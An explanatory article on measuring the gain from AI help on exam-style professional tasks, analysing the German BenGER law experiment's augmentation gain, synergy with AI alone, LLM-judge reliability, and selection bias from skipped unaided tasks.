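# Professionals and students writing with and without AI on examination tasks: how large the gains are and what they mean

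## What is compared, and how a gain is measured

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which students and professionals in law, medicine and business solve examination-style tasks, some with an AI language model and some without. The main aim is to find out how much using AI improves the written work. Once the model is good enough to do the task by itself, researchers can also ask whether the person still adds anything. The two questions need different measures, and a single experiment can yield a large gain on the first and a loss on the second.

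### Language models and examination-style tasks

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Developers make a language model by training a neural network, a very large web of numerical connections, on an enormous amount of writing. They adjust the connections until the network predicts well how a passage continues. At that point the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with problems that take several steps to solve.

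A model composes its answers from learned patterns, and they can be false. It may cite a court decision that never existed, in prose as fluent as the rest of the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because they pass licensing exams in law and medicine but still fail at some basic tasks. So there is room for a person to improve on what a model writes, but whether people do so has to be measured.

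An examination-style professional task resembles a final exam question in one of these fields. Everyone receives the same written problem, such as the facts of a legal dispute or a patient's history and test results, and works under a time limit. An expert prepares a reference answer in advance, along with a rubric that lists what a good answer contains and how many points each part can earn. Graders score each answer against the rubric, ideally without knowing who or what produced it.

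*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), for example, set German law cases to human writers. Each writer gets a set of facts and two hours. The answer has to identify the legal rule that might apply, define its elements, tie each element to the facts and only then reach a conclusion. Points under ten headings add up to a score out of 100. The headings include whether the result is right, whether the writer spotted all the issues and how well the argument connects the law to the facts. A correct result with no argument behind it earns few points.

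As these cases also show, "unaided" usually means without a language model. People in that condition could still consult statutes, legal databases, legal literature and the internet. In the other condition, co-creation, people had the same resources and could also use any language model they liked while writing. Co-creation only permits the use of a model, so people may use one for every paragraph or hardly at all.

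Studies test AI assistance on exam questions, even though most people care about the work itself, mainly because real work is very hard to compare. No two lawyers get the same client with the same problem, and whether the advice was good may only become clear years later, partly by luck. With a fixed case and a fixed rubric, a difference in scores has far fewer possible causes. The model can also take the same exam without a person, which it could hardly do with a client's case. The professions already rely on such exams to decide who may practise, so the scores are meaningful to people in the field.

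The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that AI systems often do better in tests than in real use, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. A writer working on an exam case, for example, is given all the relevant facts, unlike one working for a client. A model may also have been trained on old exam questions, in which case its score partly reflects memory. That would inflate the score of the AI alone and very likely the scores of people who rely on it. A gain on exam cases therefore does not by itself show a gain in practice.

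### Augmentation gain and synergy

Two measures are based on three average scores: those of people working unaided, people working with AI, and the AI working alone on the same cases under the same rubric.

**Augmentation gain** = (average with AI) − (average unaided)

**Synergy** = (average with AI) − (average unaided or average of the AI alone, whichever is higher)

The distinction follows *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) applies the same two measures to newer experiments with generative AI.

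On a hypothetical exam marked out of 100, people working unaided average 60, the AI alone averages 75, and people working with the AI average 72. The augmentation gain is 72 − 60 = 12 points. The AI is the better of the two working alone, so the synergy is 72 − 75 = −3 points.

Both numbers are correct, and they measure different comparisons. People with the AI averaged twelve points more than people without it, which is a big improvement, and anyone taking this exam would want the AI. But the model's own answers would have averaged three points more than the answers people wrote with its help. Some people may have overruled a correct conclusion or cut a paragraph that would have earned marks, and others may have barely used the model. We can't tell from the averages alone which of these happened.

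A large gain can go with negative synergy because both depend on how good the AI is. Whenever the AI alone beats the unaided person, the second formula reduces to

synergy = augmentation gain − (average of the AI alone − average unaided)

which in the example is 12 − 15 = −3. A strong model gives people a lot to gain from using it, and it also sets a high bar for the combination to clear. Suppose that everybody in the example had simply copied out the model's answer, word for word. Their average would have been 75, for a gain of 15 points and a synergy of zero. That is the largest gain so far, and the people contributed nothing to it.

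The table keeps the people's scores as they were in the example and changes only the AI's.

| Unaided | AI alone | With AI | Augmentation gain | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 72 | 12 | 12 |
| 60 | 66 | 72 | 12 | 6 |
| 60 | 75 | 72 | 12 | −3 |
| 60 | 90 | 72 | 12 | −18 |

Many experiments never have the AI do the task alone, so their results cannot distinguish between these four rows. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on human and computer chess, points out that without an AI-alone score, better work by people with AI shows augmentation but not whether there is synergy. The review also notes that when the outcome of interest is what the person learned, there is no meaningful AI-alone score, so only augmentation can be measured.

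*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) splits the definition into two tests for decisions that are either right or wrong. The final decision must be right more often than the person's own would have been, and more often than the AI's. The same tests work for exam scores. In the invented example, the combination's score of 72 passes the first test because it beats the person's 60, but fails the second because the AI alone scores 75.

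Whether synergy is the right measure depends on whether the AI can be used alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone grant that most people who discuss the potential of combining humans and AI have synergy in mind, since otherwise one would just use the better of the two. But they also point out that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. If a physician has to make the diagnosis, the hospital can only choose between a physician with AI and a physician without it, so the relevant figure is the 12 points rather than the −3, which is a comparison with the AI alone.

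Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. A person whose clumsy editing loses three points per case may still be worth keeping if they catch the one invented precedent that would have made the client lose. That benefit will not show in the score if the rubric deducts the same few points for a fabricated source as for a missing definition. Neither measure includes time or money unless somebody scores those as well. Negative synergy is a reason to examine what the person is doing, but it is not enough on its own to justify removing them.

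The AI-alone score also depends on the model and its instructions, so a better model or prompt would change it. The comparison is cleanest when the model tested alone is the same one that people had available. If people used last year's model and the researchers then test this year's, part of any negative synergy is the difference between the two models. For the same reason, both figures can become outdated, and a synergy measured with one model may not hold for its successor.

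### How experiments produce these numbers

Experimenters call each condition in a comparison an **arm**. A typical experiment has an unaided arm and a co-creation arm, and better experiments add one in which the AI works alone.

If people could choose their arm, the keenest or most able might all choose AI, and their scores would then reflect their motivation or ability as well as any effect of the AI. **Random assignment** prevents this by letting chance decide who goes in which arm. With enough people, the groups then start out alike on average, both in traits researchers can measure, such as past grades, and in those they cannot, such as motivation, so a later difference in scores can be attributed to the AI. This holds only if the arms do not later lose answers unequally, a problem that the What Works Clearinghouse's *Assessing Attrition Bias*, a US government guide to judging education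 trials, discusses at length.

These experiments randomly assign access to AI. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, distinguishes the effect of being assigned to a treatment from the effect of following it. Here, the first is the effect of being allowed to use AI and the second is the effect of using it. If a third of the co-creation arm ignores the model, the arm's average gain will usually be smaller than the gain among people who used it.

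Even with perfect random assignment, a second experiment with different people would give a somewhat different result. Researchers express this uncertainty with a **95% confidence interval**, a range around the measured gain. If they repeated the study many times and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* lists it as a misreading to say that any one range has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The interval is narrower when more people take part and wider when scores vary more.

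If the invented experiment had 50 people in each arm and scores had a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 20 points, the 95% interval for the 12-point gain would run from about 4 to 20. That interval excludes zero, so AI clearly helps, but the gain could be modest or very large. With 200 people per arm, the interval shrinks to about 8 to 16. Synergy is harder to establish because it is often smaller than the gain. With 50 answers from the AI alone and the same spread, the interval around the synergy of −3 would run from about −11 to 5, so the experimenters could not tell whether people made the AI's work worse, improved it or made no difference.

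Having each person work both with and without AI can give a more precise estimate from the same number of people. When the comparison is between groups, some of the variation in scores arises because some people are better at exams than others. Comparing each person with themselves gives a **paired estimate**, which removes that source of variation. If 50 people in the invented experiment each worked both ways, and their individual gains had a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would run from about 6 to 18 points, which is narrower than before even with half as many people.

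In this design, each person needs at least two cases, because nobody can sensibly solve the same one twice, and the researchers have to make sure that the easier cases do not fall mostly in one arm. Carryover is another risk. Someone who has just watched a model structure a legal argument may write a better one unaided an hour later, which would make the measured gain too small.

The studies use different marking scales, so a gain of 12 points out of 100 cannot be compared directly with a gain of 2 points out of 18. Dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores gives a **standardized effect size**, which can be compared across scales. In the invented example, it is 12 / 20 = 0.6. Most meta-analyses report a version called Hedges' *g*, which uses the pooled standard deviation of both arms and corrects a slight upward bias in small samples. The What Works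 Clearinghouse equates an effect size of 0.25 with moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. By the same arithmetic, 0.6 moves the student to about the 73rd.

Effect sizes from different studies are harder to compare when ability varies more in one group than in another. If the same 12-point gain had occurred among people of very similar ability, whose scores had a standard deviation of 10, the effect size would have been 1.2, even though the AI had helped them no more. Higgins and colleagues caution that the method assumes differences in spread between studies come from the scales rather than from the people. That assumption is doubtful when one study recruits first-year students and another recruits a mix of students and experienced practitioners.

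Percentage gains are a worse measure because they depend on where the scale starts. Going from 60 to 72 is a gain of 20%, but if the examiner had set zero at what is now 50, the same answers would have scored 10 and 22, a gain of 120%.

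## German law exam cases written with and without AI

BenGER is a benchmark for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of 596 exam-style cases in German law, and Nagl and colleagues built an experiment with human writers into it. A journal for law students had already published 581 of the cases, and legal experts on the team wrote the other 15 for the experiment. The TUM Legal Tech Group, the Munich research group that runs the project, announced in October 2026 that EMNLP, a major language technology conference, had accepted the paper.

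### Subsumption in four steps

German students learn to solve cases by *subsumption*, which means applying a statute to the facts one requirement at a time. Suppose a shopper slips a chocolate bar into her jacket, and a store detective stops her before she reaches the till. Theft under section 242 of the German Criminal Code requires, among other things, that she has "taken" something that belongs to someone else. On that one requirement, a student would write something like this:

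1. Hypothesis (*Obersatz*): By putting the bar into her jacket, the shopper may have taken it.
2. Definition (*Definition*): To take a thing is to end another person's control over it, without their consent, and to establish new control.
3. Application to the facts (*Subsumtion*): The shop controlled the bar while it lay on the shelf. Once it was in her jacket, the staff could only get it back by searching her clothes. She therefore controlled it, even though she was still inside the shop, and the shop had not agreed to this.
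4. Result (*Ergebnis*): She took the bar.

The student then works through the other requirements in the same way, such as whether the woman in the case meant to keep the bar, and only then decides whether she committed theft. Students must give their reasoning before the result in these exams, although German courts state the result first in their judgments.

An answer's weakness usually shows in the third step. An answer can state the right rule and result, and sound convincing, without explaining which facts satisfy the rule. But each step is a separate part of the text, so a grader can check whether it is there.

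### The participants and the two arms

Thirty-three people wrote answers at an event called the Benchathon. Five had no legal training, 14 were law students and seven had finished their studies. The other seven were *Referendare*, trainees in the two-year practical stage after the first state examination. The 15 cases covered civil, criminal and public law, and were harder than introductory exercises but easier than a full state exam. The cases were unpublished when the AI systems answered them, so the systems could not have memorised the solutions.

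For each task, the researchers randomly assigned participants to work unaided or with the option of using AI. Both arms had two hours. Participants in the co-creation arm who used a language model did so through their own accounts. The researchers did not record which models they used and graded only the final text.

The study collected 65 unaided answers and 155 co-created with AI. The numbers differ largely because participants could skip tasks, and less experienced participants skipped unaided tasks more often. This weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

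### A gain of 15.7 points

Answers written without AI averaged 50.0 points out of 100 and those co-created with AI averaged 65.7, an augmentation gain of 15.7 points. The published intervals suggest that the scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the standardized effect size was roughly 1.1. The table also shows how four leading AI models scored on the same cases without human help.

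| Who wrote the answers | Answers | Average score | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, unaided | 65 | 50.0 | 52% |
| People, co-creation | 155 | 65.7 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 15 | 69.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 15 | 68.3 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 15 | 66.6 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15 | 58.9 | 73% |

The pass rate rose as much as it did, from 52% to 88%, in large part because the pass mark of 50 points was also the average score of the unaided answers. Many answers were therefore close to the pass mark, and a moderate improvement was enough for them to pass. The same 15.7-point gain would have changed the pass rate much less if the unaided average had been 70.

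German law schools use grades from 0 to 18, with 4 as the lowest pass. Nagl and colleagues put the gain from AI at about 2.8 grades, which is the result of scaling 100 points evenly down to 18. But their own conversion key assigns all scores below 50 points to grades 0 to 3, and above 50 it adds a grade every three or four points. When they convert each answer with this key and then take averages, the grade rises from 4.7 without AI to 8.5 with it. That is a gain of 3.8 grades, about one grade more than the figure in the paper's text.

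The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 9.6 to 22.4 points. Most participants wrote several answers, and answers by the same person tend to be of similar quality. To allow for this, the researchers drew participants at random, with replacement, keeping each person's answers together. They did this 2,000 times and recalculated the gain for each draw. Treating all 220 answers as independent would have given an interval that was too narrow, from 11.3 to 20.0. Even the bottom of the wider interval is a big improvement, because above the pass mark ten points are worth three grades.

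AI raised scores in all three areas of law, by 13.8 points in civil law, 13.1 in criminal law and 20.2 in public law. Unaided answers averaged between 49 and 51 in every area, so the larger gain in public law comes from higher scores for answers written with AI, which averaged 70.4 there. That larger gain may well be due to chance, because each area had only about 20 unaided answers and the interval for public law (12.2 to 28.6) overlaps a lot with the one for civil law (5.6 to 21.6).

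### Grading by a language model

All of these scores come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers against a rubric. The main judge was GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.4. It received the case, the experts' reference solution and the answer, but no information about who or what wrote the answer.

The rubric gives 20 of its 100 points for the correct result. Knowledge of the law and application to the facts are worth 15 each. Spotting the issues, choosing the right legal basis, going into depth on the hard points and following the four steps are worth 10 each, and the remaining 10 points go to organisation, terminology and care. Under the instructions, the judge must also give comparable credit to a defensible solution that differs from the reference, and must not punish one mistake twice when later reasoning depends on it. Both rules come from German examination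 law. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, explains that an examiner may not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong, and that courts check this in full.

To check the judge's grades, the researchers also had people grade 45 answers. For each case, they picked one unaided answer, one co-created answer and one AI-written answer. The human answers came from participants with roughly median expertise. Three blind graders and the person who wrote the case, who was not blind, marked each answer with the same rubric.

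On the 30 answers that people had written, with or without AI, the judge's scores correlated with the blind graders' averages at *r* = 0.76, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The judge's average score differed from theirs by only 0.01 points, so it was neither stricter nor more lenient overall. But on a single answer it was off by 10.8 points on average, or 2.7 grades. Errors of this size mostly cancel out in an average over many answers, but a single grade that far off would be unfair to the student.

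### How much human graders disagree

A human grader would not necessarily be better for the student. The highest and lowest of the three blind scores for the same answer differed by 23.9 points on average.

German law teachers have long suspected that grades depend on who marks the exam, and Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every marking a different grade"), measured how much they vary. Twenty-three graders marked 15 student answers to a mock exam in administrative law, and each answer received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a model solution but no instructions on how to award points. On average, an answer's highest and lowest grades were 6.47 points apart on the 18-point scale. One answer's grades ranged from 4 to 14. Graders also disagreed about which answers should pass. Four answers had a failing average, yet 27 of the 61 grades they received were passes.

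Hufeld also estimated that only 42% of grades fall within one point of an answer's average. The estimate assumes that grades follow a bell curve with the average spread of the real grades, but Nagl and colleagues cite it as if it were a direct count.

The BenGER team's graders differed by an average of 5.2 grades between highest and lowest, which the team describes as within the range that Hufeld found. That comparison is a bit generous, because the gap between the extremes grows with the number of graders, and Hufeld had at least 15 per answer while BenGER had three. Three grades drawn at random from a bell curve with Hufeld's average spread would differ by about 3 grades on average between highest and lowest. So the BenGER graders probably disagreed more than Hufeld's did, despite having a detailed rubric. Part of the reason may be the conversion key, which turns small differences in points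 into large differences in grades above the pass mark.

Researchers often summarise such disagreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in grades that reflects real differences between answers. For a single BenGER grader, it was 0.63. Nagl reports a similar 0.58 for American law professors who graded the same essays in a 1968 study. Averaging the grades of three BenGER graders raises the correlation to 0.84, so the researchers compared the judge with averages rather than individual graders.

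The graders agreed least about the co-created answers, for which the single-grader figure was 0.46, compared with 0.71 for unaided answers and 0.69 for AI-written ones. With 15 answers of each kind, this difference could be due to chance. The figure also falls when answers are close in quality, because there is less real difference to agree on. Still, the co-created answers seem to be the hardest to grade, and the whole experiment depends on them.

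### Whether the judge can replace a human grader

If graders disagree this much, it makes little sense to expect a model to match any one of them exactly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a fairer standard. As the BenGER team applied it, the test sets aside one human grader at a time and checks, for every answer that person marked, whether the person or the model came closer to the remaining graders. The model "beats" the person if the data show that its share of closer marks is less than 15 percentage points behind the person's, an allowance made because the model is so much cheaper. The model passes if it beats at least half of the graders.

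GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five graders on the human-written answers and passed, but it beat none on the AI-written answers and failed. Five other models tested as judges also failed on the AI-written answers. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, beat one of the five graders.

Neither result is very firm. Each grader marked between 7 and 21 of the relevant answers, but the test's inventors recommend 50 to 100. With so few answers, a fail means only that the judge has not been shown to be good enough. The pass is just as uncertain, because the 95% interval for the share of graders that the judge beats runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The original test also assumes that the same people grade everything, but in BenGER three of the five graders marked each answer. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a version for this situation and finds that about 100 items are often enough, but BenGER had 45.

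Nagl, who also led the BenGER study, warns that an LLM judge's scores could correlate perfectly with those of human graders and still be three grades too high for everyone. This would not affect a ranking, but it would affect who passes. In a Polish case from the survey, researchers had an AI model write three judgments for the exam that admits people to the public-procurement appeals board. The exam committee failed all three for cardinal errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge gave them 85 to 90, even though it had been given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

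The survey also finds that nobody has properly tested whether LLM judges give credit for defensible solutions that the reference does not include. In BenGER, the judge and the human graders disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different route. Nagl concludes that LLM judges are good enough to compare AI systems and give students feedback, but not to award grades without an examiner.

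The judge in the BenGER experiment can be less accurate than a real exam would require, because the gain is the difference between two average scores. If the judge scores everyone three points too high, subtracting one average from the other removes the error. The gain is wrong only if the judge favours one arm, for instance by overrating polished AI prose, which is presumably common in the co-creation arm.

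Compared with the blind graders, five of the six judges were more generous to AI-written answers than to human-written ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave human-written answers 7 points too many and AI-written answers 18 too many. GPT-5.4-mini was the exception, with an average error close to zero on both, so it was a fortunate choice as the main judge. But its average error on AI-written answers was estimated from only 15 of them, and the 95% interval extends about nine points either way.

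### The gain according to blind human graders

The most direct check uses only the blind graders' scores and leaves out the judge's. On the 15 unaided and 15 co-created answers they marked, the gain was 13.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 29.5.

This interval includes zero, so the human grades alone do not establish that AI helped. Anyone who distrusts LLM judges altogether can fairly say that the experiment has not proved its main result. Still, the best estimate is large and positive, and most of the interval lies well above zero. With only thirty answers and graders who disagree by 24 points, the experiment could not measure a gain of this size precisely.

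The closeness of 13.6 to 15.7 is also limited evidence that the judge measured the gain accurately. Nagl and colleagues attribute the two-point difference to the change from the judge to human graders, but they compare 30 answers with 220, so the set of answers changed too. An interval this wide would also have been compatible with a judge that doubled the true gain. The blind grading therefore supports the direction of the result and makes it unlikely that the gain is entirely an artifact of the judge's grading, but the figure of 15.7 still depends on one language model's grading.

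### People with AI against the AI alone

Nagl and colleagues also compared the co-created answers with those of the leading closed models, which the public can use only through their developers' services. The four models in the table above averaged 65.8 points and people with AI averaged 65.7, so the synergy by this comparison is −0.1 points, or practically zero.

A small experiment can show a tiny difference between two averages by chance even when the true difference is larger. The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference greater than their chosen margin of 5 points in either direction. The plausible range for the difference was −3.4 to +3.3 points, which is within that margin, so they concluded that people with AI and the leading models performed equivalently.

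The result depends on which models count as leading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model, scored 58.9 and lowered the average. The other three averaged about 68, more than 2 points above people with AI. If only those three counted and the uncertainty stayed the same, the plausible range for the difference would extend to almost −6 points, and the test would fail. People with AI scored 3.6 points below Claude Opus 4.7, the best single model, although some of that gap is probably luck because each model wrote only 15 answers.

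The 5-point margin is also wider than the researchers suggest. They equate it with 0.9 grades, but by their own key it is worth about one and a half grades at this level. The range of −3.4 to +3.3 is about as narrow as it would be if 155 different people had written the co-created answers, so it probably does not account for there being only 33 writers. It also ignores error in the judge's scores, although the judge's average error on AI-written answers is uncertain by more than the margin.

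The human grades give a little independent support for a tie between people with AI and the best models. Human graders, including the people who wrote the cases, gave six answers by these four models an average of about 65 points, and they gave the co-created answers 65 too. Six answers are too few to settle the matter, but the human grades show no sign of a large gap in either direction.

The researchers say that their co-creation arm measures an "upper bound" on what people can currently achieve with off-the-shelf AI, apparently because everyone was free to pick the best tool. But some participants may have had a free account with a weak model, and some may have hardly used AI at all. The choice of model matters, because the 12 systems that the researchers tested alone ranged from 37.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4, to 69.3. Six scored below 57, and five of those did worse than the average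 unaided person. The experiment measured how this particular group did with the tools they happened to choose, and people who all had the strongest model and some training in how to use it might well have scored higher than 65.7.

For the same reason, the comparison with the AI alone is an imperfect measure of synergy. Participants who used models weaker than Claude Opus 4.7 may have improved considerably on those models' answers, whereas a group that used only Opus would have made Opus's answers slightly worse.

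The scores show what AI could do with German exam cases in the spring of 2026. The AI-written answers date from May, and the people had written theirs by the end of that month. AI companies have since replaced the models at the top of the table. By October, Nagl was preparing the survey with the help of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

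## Skipped unaided tasks in the German study and what they do to the measured gain

Participants in the BenGER experiment could skip tasks, so the 155 answers written with AI and the 65 written without it come from partly different people. All 33 participants wrote at least one answer with AI, but only 23 also wrote at least one without it.

The answers in the two arms may also cover different cases, so part of the 15.7-point gap may come from differences in people or cases rather than from the AI. This distortion, called a **selection effect**, can make a gain look too large or too small.

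Nagl and colleagues argue that skipped unaided tasks make the gain in their study look too small. They write that less experienced participants skipped these tasks more often. The unaided answers would then come mostly from stronger writers, so the unaided average of 50.0 would be too high and the measured gain of 15.7 points too small. They therefore call 15.7 points a "lower bound" on what the average participant gains, and expect that the gain would have been larger if everyone had been forced to complete every task.

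Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that voluntary exams attract stronger candidates. When Illinois made the ACT, a college entrance exam, a requirement for finishing high school, students who would have skipped it had to take it too. Clark, Rothstein and Schanzenbach (2008), in *Selection Bias in College Admissions Test Scores*, used this change to estimate how voluntary test-takers had differed from the rest, and found that they had been substantially stronger, even within the same school. But students probably skip a college entrance exam mainly because they don't plan to go to college. The Benchathon's participants had all come to an event for writing legal cases, and may have skipped tasks for other reasons.

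### The selection term

The researchers' argument is easier to check as a formula. For the people and cases behind the co-created answers, there is an average that nobody observed, namely what the same people would have scored on the same cases without AI. Adding and subtracting this unobserved average splits the gap into two parts:

**Observed gap** = true gain + selection term

**True gain** = (co-creation writers' average with AI) − (what they would have averaged unaided)

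**Selection term** = (what co-creation writers would have averaged unaided) − (actual average of the unaided answers)

The selection term is negative if the co-creation writers would have scored lower unaided than the people who actually wrote unaided. If they would have averaged 45, for example, the selection term is 45 − 50 = −5, so the measured gain of 15.7 points is too low and the true gain is 15.7 + 5 = 20.7 points. If they would have averaged 53, the selection term is +3 and the true gain is 12.7 points.

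So 15.7 is a lower bound only if the selection term is zero or negative. The researchers infer its sign from who skipped.

### Who wrote the unaided answers

Participants reported their own level of training, and Nagl and colleagues published how many answers each group submitted. These counts include eight cancelled submissions that contained no text by the participant. The researchers removed these eight before grading.

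| Training | People | Unaided | Co-creation | Unaided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal training | 5 | 5 | 28 | 15% |
| Law students | 14 | 41 | 60 | 41% |
| Graduates | 7 | 10 | 38 | 21% |
| Trainees (*Referendare*) | 7 | 16 | 30 | 35% |
| All | 33 | 72 | 156 | 32% |

The five laypeople wrote 28 answers with AI and only five without it. This fits the argument, since someone who has never studied law would struggle to spend two hours writing a German case solution.

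The other three groups don't fit this pattern. Students have the least training of the three, yet they wrote the largest share of their answers unaided. Graduates, who had finished their studies, wrote only 21% of theirs unaided, not much more than the laypeople. Among people with legal training, graduates and trainees wrote 39% of the unaided answers and 53% of the co-created ones, so the unaided answers came from a less experienced group.

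The combined effect of these patterns depends on how well each group writes without AI, and the paper does not give average scores by training level. Two invented sets of scores, both with an unaided average of about 50 as in the study, show how much the groups' unaided scores matter.

- If laypeople average 25 points unaided, students 50, and graduates and trainees 55, the co-creation writers would have averaged 47.7 unaided. The selection term is −2.4, and the true gain is about 18 points.
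- If laypeople average 40, students 45, and graduates and trainees 60, the co-creation writers would have averaged 50.6. The selection term is +0.6, and the true gain is about 15 points.

The first set seems at least as realistic as the second, because students preparing for the state exam practise this kind of writing constantly and may well be as good at it as people who graduated some years ago. But in both examples the mix of training levels changes the gain by only a few points. A larger selection effect would have to come from differences within the groups, for instance if first-year students skipped unaided tasks and students close to their exam did not. The researchers collected legal grades and self-assessed competence, which could reveal such differences, but they did not report how skipping varied with either.

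The cancelled submissions are better evidence for the researchers' argument. Seven of the eight were unaided, so people abandoned about 10% of their unaided submissions and under 1% of their co-created ones. If all eight had scored zero, as an empty exam paper would, the unaided average would have fallen to about 45, the co-creation average would have barely changed, and the gap would have grown to about 20 points. Scoring them all as zero is probably too harsh, because people can leave for reasons other than being stuck, but it shows that excluding these submissions made the gain look smaller.

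### Comparing people with themselves

The researchers also compared each of the 23 people who worked both with and without AI with themselves, which removes any distortion from stronger people writing more of the unaided answers. This paired estimate of the gain is 13.1 points, with a 95% interval from 8.2 to 18.0.

The result is good evidence that AI helped these 23 people, but it fits poorly with the lower-bound argument. If the pooled gap is too small because the unaided pool is too strong, removing differences between people should widen the gap. Instead, it shrank by 2.6 points.

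Nagl and colleagues present the paired estimate in a table with three other calculations of the gain, and write that all four agree in sign and "within-rounding magnitude". But the other three all give 15.7 points because they differ only in whether the researchers resampled single answers, participants or cases to calculate the interval, which neither changes the gap nor corrects for skipping. Only the paired estimate could have differed, and it does, by more than rounding. The difference may still be due to chance, since 15.7 lies well inside the paired estimate's interval.

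The paired estimate may understate the gain from AI because it leaves out the ten people who never wrote unaided, and they may be the ones who gain most. Someone who can't write a case solution without help has the most room to improve.

Both estimates use the same unaided answers, since the 23 wrote all of them, but they differ in which co-created answers they include and in how much each person counts. If the weighting made little difference, the gap shrank because the 23 scored lower with AI than the other ten did. The ten may have been strong writers who preferred to work with AI, in which case the unaided answers understate the whole group's ability and 15.7 is too high. Or they may have been weak writers who handed most of the work to a good model. The leading models scored 65.8 on their own, so a layperson who copied out such a model's answer would have done about as well as the average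 participant with AI. If the ten were weak writers, they gained a great deal, and 15.7 is too low.

If the 23 gained 13.1 points on average and each person counts equally, the other ten must have gained roughly 22 points on average for the gain across all 33 to reach 15.7. A gain that large is possible. For example, a layperson who would score 40 unaided and 65 with AI gains 25. But nobody knows what the ten would have scored unaided, because they skipped the unaided tasks.

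### Skipping the harder cases

Participants may also skip cases because they are difficult. Someone who gets a difficult case without AI might decline it and wait for an easier one, but attempt the same case with a model's help. The unaided answers would then cover easier cases, and their average score would be too high even if every group of participants skipped equally often.

Suppose there are two cases, everyone is equally able, and AI adds exactly 15 points to any answer. Unaided, people average 60 on the easy case and 40 on the hard one. With AI, they average 75 and 55, and since they answer both cases equally often, the co-creation average is 65. If 80% of the unaided answers are about the easy case, the unaided average is 56. The measured gain is then 9 points, although the true gain is 15.

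The paired estimate does not solve this problem, because the same person may have written unaided answers only on the easier cases. This estimate could therefore also be too low, which helps the researchers' argument. It could be too high if people skipped easy cases when working unaided, perhaps out of boredom, but that seems much less likely.

The published numbers allow only a crude check. Unaided answers made up 32% of all answers in civil law, 29% in criminal law and 27% in public law, so people did not avoid any one area much more than the others. Cases within an area could still differ greatly in difficulty. A better check would subtract the unaided average from the co-creation average for each of the 15 cases, then average the 15 differences. This would give every case the same weight in both arms, although the people answering could still differ between arms.

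### Trimming bounds

Economists can work out how wrong such a comparison could be without knowing why people dropped out. Lee (2009) developed the method in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study whether Job Corps, a US programme that gives disadvantaged young people months of schooling and job training, raised hourly wages. A lottery had decided who could enrol, but only people with jobs have wages. Four years later, about 61% of the programme group was working, compared with 57% of the control group.

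Some people in the programme group therefore had a job only because of the programme. They made up about 6.8% of the group's workers, but nobody could tell which ones they were, so Lee calculated the effect as if they were the lowest-paid and then as if they were the highest-paid. Removing the lowest-paid 6.8% gave the largest possible effect on the remaining workers' wages, a gain of just under 10%. Removing the highest-paid 6.8% gave the smallest, a loss of about 2%. These limits are called **trimming bounds**, or Lee bounds.

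The same method works for skipped exam cases. It needs random assignment and one further assumption, which is that whoever finishes a case unaided would also have finished it with AI. Every unaided answer then belongs to a person who would have answered that case in either arm. The co-creation arm contains answers of this kind too, plus extra answers by people who would have skipped the case without AI. The share of extra answers follows from the completion rates:

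**Share to trim** = (completion rate with AI − completion rate unaided) / completion rate with AI

Nagl and colleagues did not calculate trimming bounds or report how many tasks they assigned to each arm. The following calculation is therefore an illustration based on their published averages. It assumes that they assigned the same number of tasks to each arm and that the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

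1. With equal assignment, the unaided completion rate was 65/155, or 42%, of the rate with AI. The share to trim is the other 58%, which is 90 of the 155 co-created answers.
2. The published interval around the co-creation average implies a standard deviation of about 13 points. On a bell curve with that spread, the top 42% of answers average about 12.4 points above the overall average, and the bottom 42% average as far below it.
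3. If the 90 extra answers were the worst ones, the remaining 65 average 65.7 + 12.4 = 78.1, and the gain is about 28 points.
4. If the 90 extra answers were the best ones, the remaining 65 average 65.7 − 12.4 = 53.3, and the gain is about 3 points.

The true gain on cases that people would have answered either way therefore lies between about 3 and 28 points. This range doesn't include sampling error, which could easily push the lower bound below zero with only 33 participants. The bounds are wider than Lee's because more than half of the co-created answers have to be removed, whereas Lee had to remove very few workers.

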